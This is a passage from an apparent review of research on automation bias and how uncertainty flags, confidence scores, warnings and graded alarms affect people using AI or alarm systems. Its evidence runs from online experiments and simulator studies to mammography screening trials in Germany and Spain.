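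The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that four had a score below the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, which served as a warning, and four had a misleadingly high score. The first column of the table gives the published average scores. The other three columns give rough estimates, calculated from the published statistical models, of how often an average participant accepted the AI's answer.

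| What people saw | Correct decisions | Accepted right answers | Accepted errors with a low score | Accepted errors with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

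Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people agree with it more but had little other effect. Showing its confidence or its record on similar cases worked about equally well, and both raised people's accuracy significantly above that of people without AI. Most of the gain came from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers. Neither method significantly changed how often people followed the AI's errors overall. People rejected more of the errors that came with a low score but accepted more of those with a high one.

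*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for doctors from a 272-person study comparing the same five conditions. It describes the record on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the 2025 results don't support this. People who saw the record accepted more of the confident errors than people who saw only the answer. They accepted slightly fewer than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

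Showing the similar cases themselves may help more. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that examples of similar cases made people less likely to accept wrong predictions, while explanations listing the most influential features led people to follow them. Unlike a score, an example can give people new evidence to compare with the case in front of them.

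### General warnings

The simplest way to flag uncertainty is to show a single message at the start. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such messages in a simulated medical task. People saw images of fictitious tissue with dark and light cells, and had to decide from the majority colour whether the patient had a disease. Above each image was an AI label, which was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, always those with a 60–40 colour split in one direction. People could see these mistakes if they looked at the image carefully.

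| Experiment | What people read or had | Errors on images the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No accuracy information | 29% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | about 30% |
| | Warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% |
| | The same warning | 32% |
| | The same warning, but no AI | 4% |

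In the first experiment, only the message about errors made a significant difference, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the third, which was meant to replicate the second. Even when warned, people with the AI made eight times as many errors on these images as people without it.

The warnings did not make people reject correct labels. In the third experiment, the AI correctly labelled the images with the opposite 40–60 split, which were about as hard to judge. People made errors on 5% of these images with a warning and 3% without one, compared with 13% for people who had no AI. Checking was again easy, since a glance at the image was enough. If checking took ten minutes, people might ignore the same warning or distrust all of the AI's output.

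In the third experiment, participants who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%, whether or not they had read a warning. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, but not when to check its output more carefully.

The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made its characteristic mistake on 24% of the relevant images, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI.

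### Deciding first and seeing the reasons

A designer can make people think before they see any output, instead of marking doubtful outputs. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied such measures, called "cognitive forcing functions". In their summary of this research, Cao and colleagues write that delaying the advice or slowing people down significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations.

Yet Cao and colleagues' own participants all decided before seeing the AI's advice, and more than half the time they still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell whether participants would have done worse that way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests that deciding first may improve people's reliance on the AI overall without helping them recognise the cases in which the AI is more accurate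 than they are.

Explanations are another alternative, and how well they work seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support with an AI that was right on six of ten questions. One experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test:

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
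|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities made people trust both right and wrong answers less. People corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers but accepted 7.5 points fewer of the right ones, and since most answers were right, overall accuracy fell slightly. The language model's explanations helped people correct more wrong answers and accept more right ones, probably because a reader can follow a written argument and find the faulty step.

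The results were different for 100 people who solved visual puzzles by finding the missing picture in a pattern. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and no form of support led to significantly higher accuracy than the AI's answer alone. In a study of 27 people, explanations for the same kind of puzzle raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

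With 20 people per group, Cohen and colleagues can show that the best support differed between the two experiments, but they cannot show why. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles, so the quality of the explanations may matter as much as the type of task.

By the study's calculation, accuracy would have been 69.5% if the puzzle system had decided whenever its top answer was well ahead of the second and left the rest to people. Accuracy was 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided everything. The calculation reuses the same people's answers, but the difference is in the same direction as in the fact-checking experiment where the AI decided the confident cases.

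### Flagging one label more than another

None of these experiments flagged one label more readily than another, but Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when doing so would be worthwhile. In their first-person group, hedging led to 3 fewer correct decisions per 100 right answers and 8.4 more per 100 wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, hedging is worthwhile for outputs that are right less than 74% of the time.

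In the hospital example, accepting a wrong "clear" is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If doctors reacted to hedges as these participants did, hedging "clear" would do more good than harm unless more than 98% of those outputs were right. For "disease", rejecting a correct output is 20 times as bad as accepting a wrong one, so hedging would help only if fewer than 12% were right. The calculation ignores the time spent checking, and the estimates of 3 and 8.4 are both uncertain. But the two thresholds are so far apart that a single hedging rule would work badly for at least one of the labels.

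Users may already apply some of this caution themselves. Only a fifth of the skin images showed cancer, but Cao and colleagues' participants first answered "cancer" 59% of the time. When the AI disagreed, people who had said "cancer" had 60% lower odds of switching than people who had said "benign". Adding flags to "benign" outputs without checking how cautious users already are may cause many false alarms.

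Vicente and Matute looked for a similar difference but did not find a reliable one. In their second experiment, people who received no warning followed 35% of the AI's wrong "positive" labels and 24% of its wrong "negative" ones, but the type of error had no significant effect. They note that the participants were not doctors and that nothing in the task made one error more serious than the other.

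### How often to flag

A designer also has to decide how doubtful an output must be to get a flag. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A loose setting might flag 40 of the wrong outputs and 190 of the right ones, while a strict setting might flag 20 wrong and 20 right.

| Setting | Flags | Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | Errors without a flag | Share of unflagged outputs that are wrong |
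|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 230 | 17% | 10 | 1.3% |
| Strict | 40 | 50% | 30 | 3.1% |

The usual argument against the loose setting is that people will stop checking flags after many false alarms. The argument against the strict setting is that people will trust all 960 unflagged outputs, including the 30 that are wrong.

The income experiment partly measures the second danger. By the estimates above, showing confidence reduced the acceptance of errors with a low score by about 12 percentage points and increased the acceptance of errors with a high score by about 9. At those rates, scores must be low for roughly 44% of all errors before showing them reduces the number of errors that people accept. The strict setting catches only 40%, so people would accept slightly more errors than if they saw no score. The loose setting catches 80% and would clearly help. This assumes that people react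 the same way however common the flags are, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

The medical experiment did not show the same danger. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% for people who saw no hedges. People in the first-person group did better on those answers, at 43.6%, perhaps because the hedges made them more careful with every answer. The two experiments may differ because a confident error in the income experiment came with a high number, which gave people a reason to trust it, while an unhedged medical answer only lacked a warning. If so, marking only the doubtful outputs would be safer than putting a score on every output. But the medical hedges were random and people got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn what a missing hedge meant. No experiment here compared the two displays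 directly.

These experiments did not test the first danger, that people ignore frequent flags, because none of them varied how often flags appeared while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues' participants saw only eight answers in about 20 minutes, which is too few for anyone to tire of hedges. However, a few thought that the system hedged to avoid liability or to appear more human, and people who believe that have little reason to check when it hedges. Studies of trained operators, some of whom worked with alarms graded by likelihood, provide better evidence on frequent false alarms.

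## Simulator and reader studies with trained operators

Pilots, soldiers and doctors worked with imperfect alarms and identification aids long before current AI systems. Researchers study these operators in simulators, where they do a version of their job, and in reader studies, where doctors judge stored images with a machine's help. Some of the basic experiments on alarms used students or paid volunteers, but gave them tasks that resemble operators' work, with several things to watch at once.

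### What an alarm is worth

An alarm system is a classifier with two labels, "alarm" and silence. Suppose such a system checks 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a disease. With a low alarm threshold, it detects 99% of the ill patients but gives false alarms for 10% of the healthy ones. With a higher threshold, it detects 80% and gives false alarms for 1%.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
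| True alarms | 99 | 80 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 45% |
| Ill patients missed | 1 | 20 |
| Ill patients among those without an alarm | 1 in 8,911 | 1 in 491 |

Changing the alarm threshold changes how reliable both labels are. At the low threshold, a patient with no alarm is almost certainly healthy, but ten out of eleven alarms are false. At the high threshold, nearly half of alarms are correct, but a patient with no alarm is 18 times as likely to have a disease as at the low threshold.

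With the hospital's costs from the theory section (100 for a missed disease and 1 for a careful review), the low threshold costs 1,189 and the high one 2,179 if staff review every alarm. But people who know that most alarms are false may stop responding to some of them. The low threshold becomes the more costly one if staff skip more than about 11% of its alarms, at the same rate for ill and healthy patients, but would still review every alarm at the high threshold.

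### How false alarms and misses affect operators

In work published in 2001 and 2004, Meyer separated two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means relaxing and turning to other work when there is no alarm, which is a narrower meaning than in most research on AI advice. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors of omission.

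False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that experiments by Dixon and Wickens and by Maltz and Shinar tend to support this. Operators respond late or not at all after many false alarms. If the system has often missed events, they keep checking the raw data and have less attention left for everything else.

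Wickens and Colcombe tested air traffic alerts on student pilots in 2007. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a task similar to flying level, while they watched a small display of nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the alert was meant to warn them of conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three miles. In the first experiment, the two-level version of the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, its threshold was lower, and it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms.

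The pilots complied less with the second alert, as Meyer's distinction predicts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. They had also predicted that responding slowly might improve accuracy, because a pilot who waits sees the other aircraft at closer range. This benefit doesn't extend to a doctor who waits before opening a scan.

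Their conclusion is unlikely to hold for rare events. More than half of the aircraft in the experiments were real conflicts, so even the second alert was right 72% of the time. People would probably respond less often to an alarm that is right 9% of the time, since experiments over some 20 years have consistently found that they respond to fewer alarms as the share of true ones falls. The threshold also differed between two experiments rather than between groups within one, so something else may have contributed to the difference.

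However, Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Alarms with more than one level

Graded alarms, an early form of flagging, indicate how likely it is that something is wrong instead of only sounding or staying silent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested them in 1988 with only four participants, who did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or "no signal" condition. A simulated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alarms can improve how people divide their attention and don't necessarily add to the load on it.

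The patient example shows why a graded alarm might work. If the system uses both thresholds, it gives

- 179 alarms, of which 45% are right,
- 910 warnings, of which 2% are right, and
- silence for the other 8,911 patients, one of whom is ill.

If staff review every alarm and ignore every warning, the expected cost is 2,179, the same as with the high threshold alone. Each warning they review lowers it, down to 1,189 if they review them all. Staff may still learn to ignore warnings, but they have less reason to ignore alarms.

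Wiczorek and Manzey found this pattern in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), an experiment with 60 people who were not professional operators. The participants ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while monitoring its products, with a new container to judge every 8 seconds. One group had an ordinary alarm, which turned red for 68 of every 100 containers. The other group had a graded alarm, which marked the same number but turned red for only 16, of which 14 were faulty, and amber for the other 52. Half of each group could check a picture of a container's contents before deciding.

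| | Ordinary alarm | Graded system, red | Graded system, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check available: acted on it | about 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Check available: acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Check available: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Without the check, people with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions about containers. With the check, the two groups did equally well. In both cases, people with the graded system got more of the ordering done.

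The graded system saved time because people trusted the red alarms, which reduced the number of checks from about 63 to about 54 per 100 containers. This is not evidence that flags make people check doubtful outputs more, since people checked 92% of both the amber warnings and the ordinary alarms. In the experiments with prediction sets, much of the benefit likewise seemed to come from cases where people could safely accept the answer.

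Two of the 16 red alarms were false, so people who act on 63% of red alarms without checking will probably repair a good container now and then. That is a minor mistake in a factory, but a similar mistake in a hospital might be serious. Checking was also unusually easy, because the picture took little time to read and always showed whether the alarm was correct.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared alarms with different numbers of levels. People made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with a binary alarm, and the fewest with four.

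Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, however, gained nothing overall from a three-level alert. In the first experiment, they responded faster with it when the flying task was easy and slower when it was hard. The design of the middle level may explain the lack of benefit. It marked aircraft on course to pass at three or four miles, right at the limit for a conflict, which were also the hardest for a pilot to judge by eye. So the alert left pilots to judge the doubtful cases where they had least to add, as the classifier did with the general public in the census-income experiment.

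### Changing confidence in the cockpit

The best early evidence for showing confidence case by case comes from a study of experienced pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, where a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the network was overall, and half also saw its continually updated confidence.

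Pilots who saw the network's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated its accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working.

That last result bears most directly on automation bias, because a pilot who reverses a decision has noticed evidence against it and acted on that evidence. It also suggests why confidence scores helped here but did little in the income experiment. The aircraft's behaviour gave the pilots new information after they had followed the advice, so a low score prompted them to watch for something they could see.

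The comparison group makes the study more useful than many later ones. Both groups had information about reliability, so the difference between them must come from knowing it for each case. With 15 pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the pilots were professionals doing a task close to their real work.

### A label that means "don't know"

In combat identification aids, one label is much more trustworthy than the other. A soldier points the device at someone, and if that person carries a working transponder, the device displays "friend". If no transponder replies, it displays "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

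Suppose transponders work for 90% of friendly soldiers. If half the people in an area are friends and half are enemies, about 9% of those labeled "unknown" are friends. If 80% are friends, the figure rises to 29% with the same device. The "friend" label is always right in both areas. A soldier who knew only a single figure for the aid's accuracy would have very little guidance on what to do when the display reads "unknown".

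Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested such an aid in 2009 with 24 people in a simulated combat task. They varied the reliability of the "unknown" label and told half of the participants how reliable it was. This half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others, who had to work out the reliability from experience. So when one label is much less reliable than the other, giving users even one fixed reliability figure can help, as long as it describes that label and not the whole system.

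*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, an older live-fire study, came closer to real conditions. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid was correct either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability made a significant difference.

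### Officer cadets and labelled video

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found no such effect in experiments they ran in 2024. Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared carrying either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). They aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot.

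The researchers added text labels to some clips to imitate a system that identifies objects. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had an incorrect one and the rest had none. In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see the objects too well to need labels, so they ran a second round in which 27 other cadets saw the same clips darkened and blurred.

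| Label | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The published text assigns these figures to one of the two sets of clips, but they average out to the accuracy for both sets together.)

None of the differences is significant, and on the blurred video the cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that worry and optimism about such labels may both be premature. That is fair for easy scenes, but the experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect, since chance alone could produce a difference between two rows of about 8 percentage points for the clear video and 12 for the blurred one.

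A more basic problem is that the labels were right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, so cadets were right to ignore them. The study therefore can't show how they would treat a system accurate enough to be useful, and the researchers recommend 80% reliability for future experiments. Many participants reported losing trust in the labels after the first mistake. The mistakes were also easy to spot, at least in the clear video, and earlier alarm research has found that obvious errors can change how much people depend on a system.

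Most of the cadets' own errors were decisions to shoot a person holding a camera. The researchers estimated that when the person wore military clothing and the label was incorrect, cadets made the right decision 94% of the time for a rifle but only 32% of the time for a camera, which had an unusual shape, so they shot about two thirds of the people holding a camera. These figures suggest a readiness to shoot, whereas the published discussion describes a tendency to hesitate before shooting.

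A designer needs to know whether a correct "camera" label would have prevented some of those shots. The statistical model can't show this, because it estimates a single effect of labels for armed and unarmed people together. If a label prevented wrong shots but also made cadets slower to recognise rifles, it could look useless on average, although the two errors have very different consequences.

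The cadets were very confident throughout, even when they were wrong. When asked about incorrect labels, 34% said the label had negatively affected their decision after the clear clips, and 45% said so after the blurred ones. They reported a negative effect from correct labels in 19% of cases with clear clips and 25% with blurred ones. The researchers think the cadet had probably misjudged the scene in these cases and the label contradicted them.

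The labels came without confidence values. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose adding them in future experiments to better understand trust in such systems. Because the errors were lopsided, it would make sense to vary the confidence for "weapon" and "harmless object" separately.

### Pathologists and radiologists

The pathology study described earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions*, reports an automation-bias rate of 7%. This is the 38 estimates that went from right to wrong after the expert saw the AI's output, divided by all 560 assisted estimates. The rate understates how often a wrong output misleads an expert who had been right, because in many of the 560 cases the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If, for example, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images and the experts had judged 80% of those correctly on their own, wrong outputs could have misled them in only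 112 cases, and the 38 would be 34% of those.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common genetic test. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again with the AI at least two weeks later. Nobody judged the images twice without the AI. Experts often disagree about such images, and one person's two estimates of the same image may differ too, so a few of the 38 harmful changes and of the 29 helpful ones may have had nothing to do with the AI.

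For half of the images, the experts had only 10 seconds. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without. Those made under time pressure were further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19, but with so few cases this could be chance. There is clearer evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had to hurry. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without.

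More experienced experts moved less. Each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15, lowered the score by about 0.06. The most experienced group, which had only two members, would therefore score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Experts who felt more confident while working with the AI followed it more, so a user's confidence does not reliably show that they have checked the AI's output.

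If an expert estimates a sample at above 25% when it is really below, the genetic test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the opposite error as generally less harmful. A system for this task should therefore require more certainty to output "above 25%" than "below 25%", and it should flag estimates close to 25%.

Dratsch and colleagues found a stronger effect of experience in a 2023 study of 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figures were

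- 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists,
- 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and
- 45.5% for very experienced ones.

If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, wrong suggestions reduced even the most experienced group's accuracy by more than a third. Much of the large gap between this figure and the 7% for pathologists comes from the different denominators. Dratsch and colleagues looked only at cases with a wrong suggestion, while the pathology study divided by all cases.

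Neither study tested whether flagging the doubtful outputs would have helped. Kim, Bahl and colleagues came closer to testing this with a mammography system that marked each prediction as reliable or uncertain. Radiologists found more cancers with those marks, but this may have been because they looked more closely at uncertain "negative" predictions, as designers hope, or because they trusted reliable "positive" ones more. Figures for each combination of label and mark would distinguish these explanations and show how many cancers the radiologists missed when the system marked a wrong "negative" as reliable.

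### Staged errors and rare ones

These studies are more relevant to workplaces than online experiments with the general public because their participants are skilled. An instructor pilot knows what an aircraft on the verge of a stall feels like, and a pathologist knows which tissue is easy to misjudge. But participants encounter errors much more often than they would at work. The traffic alert was wrong for one aircraft in four, the suggestions given to radiologists were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, and the labels given to cadets were wrong half the time.

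Researchers have little choice, because silent misses are so rare. In the patient example with the low threshold, a doctor would meet one silent miss in 10,000 patients, so a study that needed 30 would have to include 300,000 patients. Even with the high threshold, it would have to include 15,000, which is more than any group of volunteers can work through in a simulator.

Simulator studies usually include more errors than operators would see in practice, which probably changes how people behave. The cadets saw a wrong label within minutes and stopped trusting the system. A doctor whose system has been right for six months has had no such experience and may have lost the habit of checking. These studies may therefore underestimate how readily people accept a rare wrong "clear".

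The lack of real consequences could have the opposite effect, since no one is harmed when a simulated aircraft stalls or a cadet in a simulation shoots someone holding a camera. Accountability for overall performance reduced errors in Skitka's experiments, so operators may take more care when a patient or passenger depends on them. The net effect is hard to predict and may differ between labels, because operators have to respond to an alarm but have nothing to do when no alarm sounds.

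The high rate of trouble distorts comparisons within a study less. McGuirl and Sarter's two groups flew the same number of approaches with the same kind of aid, and both faced that high rate. The finding that showing pilots a changing confidence level prevented stalls is therefore more likely to carry over to real flights than the stall rates themselves.

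## Systems in daily use and the rules that cover them

Screening clinics in several European countries have tried AI on the mammograms of women who were waiting for their results. Cancers and AI errors occur at their usual low rates in these studies, and wrongly clearing a mammogram can harm a patient, so the studies avoid the main weaknesses of simulator studies. However, clinics usually change several things at once when they adopt a system, which makes it hard to tell how much the flags contributed.

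### Two cut-offs in German screening

The largest study is PRAIM, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 German sites screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. Two radiologists read each examination (double reading), and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used the AI software, and in 59% of these examinations only one did.

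The software is a later version of the system that Leibig and colleagues tested on stored records. It uses a separate model for each of its two labels, one tuned to miss as few cancers as possible and the other to raise few false alarms. The developers set the cut-offs on older records so that the software would mark about 60% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. In PRAIM the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, close to the targets. The table shows the results for the AI-supported group.

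| Machine's output | Share of examinations | What the radiologist sees | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag in the list of cases, before opening the images | 16 seconds |
| Neither | 39.1% | Nothing | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | Nothing at first, then an alert if the radiologist calls the examination normal | 99 seconds |

The software can also list the tagged examinations separately, so a radiologist can read them quickly one after another. An alert marks the suspicious region on the image, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it.

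Unlike most flags in the experiments, this design tags the confident outputs and leaves the doubtful ones blank. A missing tag means the classifier was not confident that the woman was healthy, but it doesn't distinguish a doubtful case from a highly suspicious one. Radiologists therefore have to look for a tumour themselves before they get any help.

Radiologists spent about half as long on tagged examinations as on those with neither output. Some of that difference would probably exist without the tag, since clearly normal images are easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they can't tell how much of the difference the tag caused.

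### What radiologists did with the alerts

The alerts appeared for about one in every 117 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 (48%). The consensus conferences then recalled 541 of the women, of whom 204 had cancer.

At least 9% of the alerts were therefore right, in a population where screening detected cancer in about 0.6% of women. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. The researchers plan to follow these women for two to three years, which should show whether the rejections were good judgement or under-reliance.

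The alarm experiments suggested that people respond less often when most alarms are false. Radiologists still accepted nearly half of these alerts, perhaps because alerts were rare and accepting one only sent the case to a conference.

Eisemann and colleagues, who ran PRAIM, write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because they count an alert as shown if the radiologist using the software saw nothing suspicious, even if the second radiologist had already noticed the tumour.

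### Did the "normal" tag cause automation bias?

A radiologist who sees a "normal" tag before opening an image may look at it less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues suggest this could be useful, because the tag "may exploit automation bias" to prevent unnecessary recalls.

The published counts allow a rough check. The machine also classified the control group's examinations, but most of the radiologists reading them did not see the results. The table compares women whose examinations the machine classified as normal.

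| Per 1,000 women classified as normal | AI-supported group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalls | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The tag does not seem to have prevented recalls, which were slightly more common in the AI-supported group. But radiologists in that group found only 20 cancers among the tagged women, and at the control group's rate they would have found about 36. Automation bias could explain the shortfall, but if radiologists had accepted the tag without looking, they should also have recalled fewer women, and they did not. The figures are not adjusted for differences between the radiologists in the two groups, and counts of 20 and 25 cancers are small enough that the gap could be due to chance.

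Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts helped them find far more, so a system with only the tag would be much harder to justify.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. The clinics would have missed the 20 cancers but avoided 1,885 recalls of healthy women, or about 94 for each cancer. If a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the theory section's hospital example, it would be better not to read these images, even before counting the radiologists' time. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 200 times as bad might still want people to read them.

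### Radiologists chose when to use the system

PRAIM's main results are estimates from a statistical model, and they differ considerably from the raw figures:

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported, raw | Control, raw | AI-supported, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI support (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small reduction in recalls could be due to chance.

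The adjustment was necessary because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the tagged examinations and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI software initially could not enlarge all four breast views together, and consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same program.

This habit can distort a comparison. Suppose 600 of 1,000 women have a "normal" tag and no cancer, and 6 of the other 400 have cancer. A radiologist who uses the AI software only for the 600 will appear to find no cancers with it and 15 per 1,000 without it, even if the software makes no difference.

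To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the probability that each examination would be AI-supported, given which radiologists read it and whether the software classified it as normal. They gave each AI-supported examination a weight of 1 minus that probability, and each control examination a weight equal to it. If a pair of radiologists used the software for 90 of 100 examinations it classified as normal, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both sets have a total weight of 9. Pairs who always or never used the software contribute almost nothing.

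The researchers chose this method after testing several on simulated data with the same kind of bias. They also analysed a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could have missed a bias more than half as large as the main result.

The adjustment also treated all untagged examinations alike. The AI rated 3.7% of them as highly suspicious in the AI-supported group and 3.3% in the control group. If that difference remained after the adjustment for radiologists, it would slightly exaggerate the benefit of AI.

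The recall result depends on the adjustment even more than the detection result does. The radiologists' habit filled the AI-supported group with easy, normal examinations, which should have lowered its raw recall rate, but the rate was 16% higher than the control group's. In the model, the high rate must therefore come mainly from differences between radiologists, with those who used the software most also recalling more women in general. This is plausible, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

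It is also unclear how much the additional cancers matter to women's health. There was one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Images that nobody reads

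A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the effects of letting AI clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist, which PRAIM had only calculated. The trial included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two procedures to each woman's images. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI procedure, the AI alone cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

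The AI procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the trial abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% and describes this as no worse than ordinary reading, but the abstract states that the AI procedure failed that test.

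In the Córdoba trial, every woman went through both procedures, so differences between groups of women could not distort the comparison. Under the ordinary procedure, radiologists also read the low-risk images, so the trial could count cancers that the AI wrongly cleared and the radiologists caught. A replay on stored records can also count these cancers, but the trial could also follow up women whom only the AI procedure would have recalled.

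About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either procedure, so the AI procedure found one more cancer for every seven additional recalls. That is clearly a good exchange if a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, which is the ratio the hospital uses.

The rules for recall may partly explain why the AI procedure increased recalls in Córdoba but apparently not in Germany. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the Córdoba programme recalls a woman if either radiologist asks for it, without a conference. In PRAIM, conferences decided against recall in half of the cases that radiologists sent them after accepting an alert. Recalling all of those women too would have raised PRAIM's recall rate by about 2 per 1,000, turning its small reduction into an increase. The benefit of a flag therefore depends partly on who checks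 the user's response to it.

Radiologists in Córdoba also knew that the machine had not cleared the images they were reading. They would have recalled about 15% of these women, compared with 5% under the ordinary procedure, in which they read every woman's images. Most of this difference is to be expected when the easy cases are missing. But the total number of recalls also rose, which fits the concern that radiologists become more willing to recall women when they see only the more suspicious images.

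### The randomised Swedish trial

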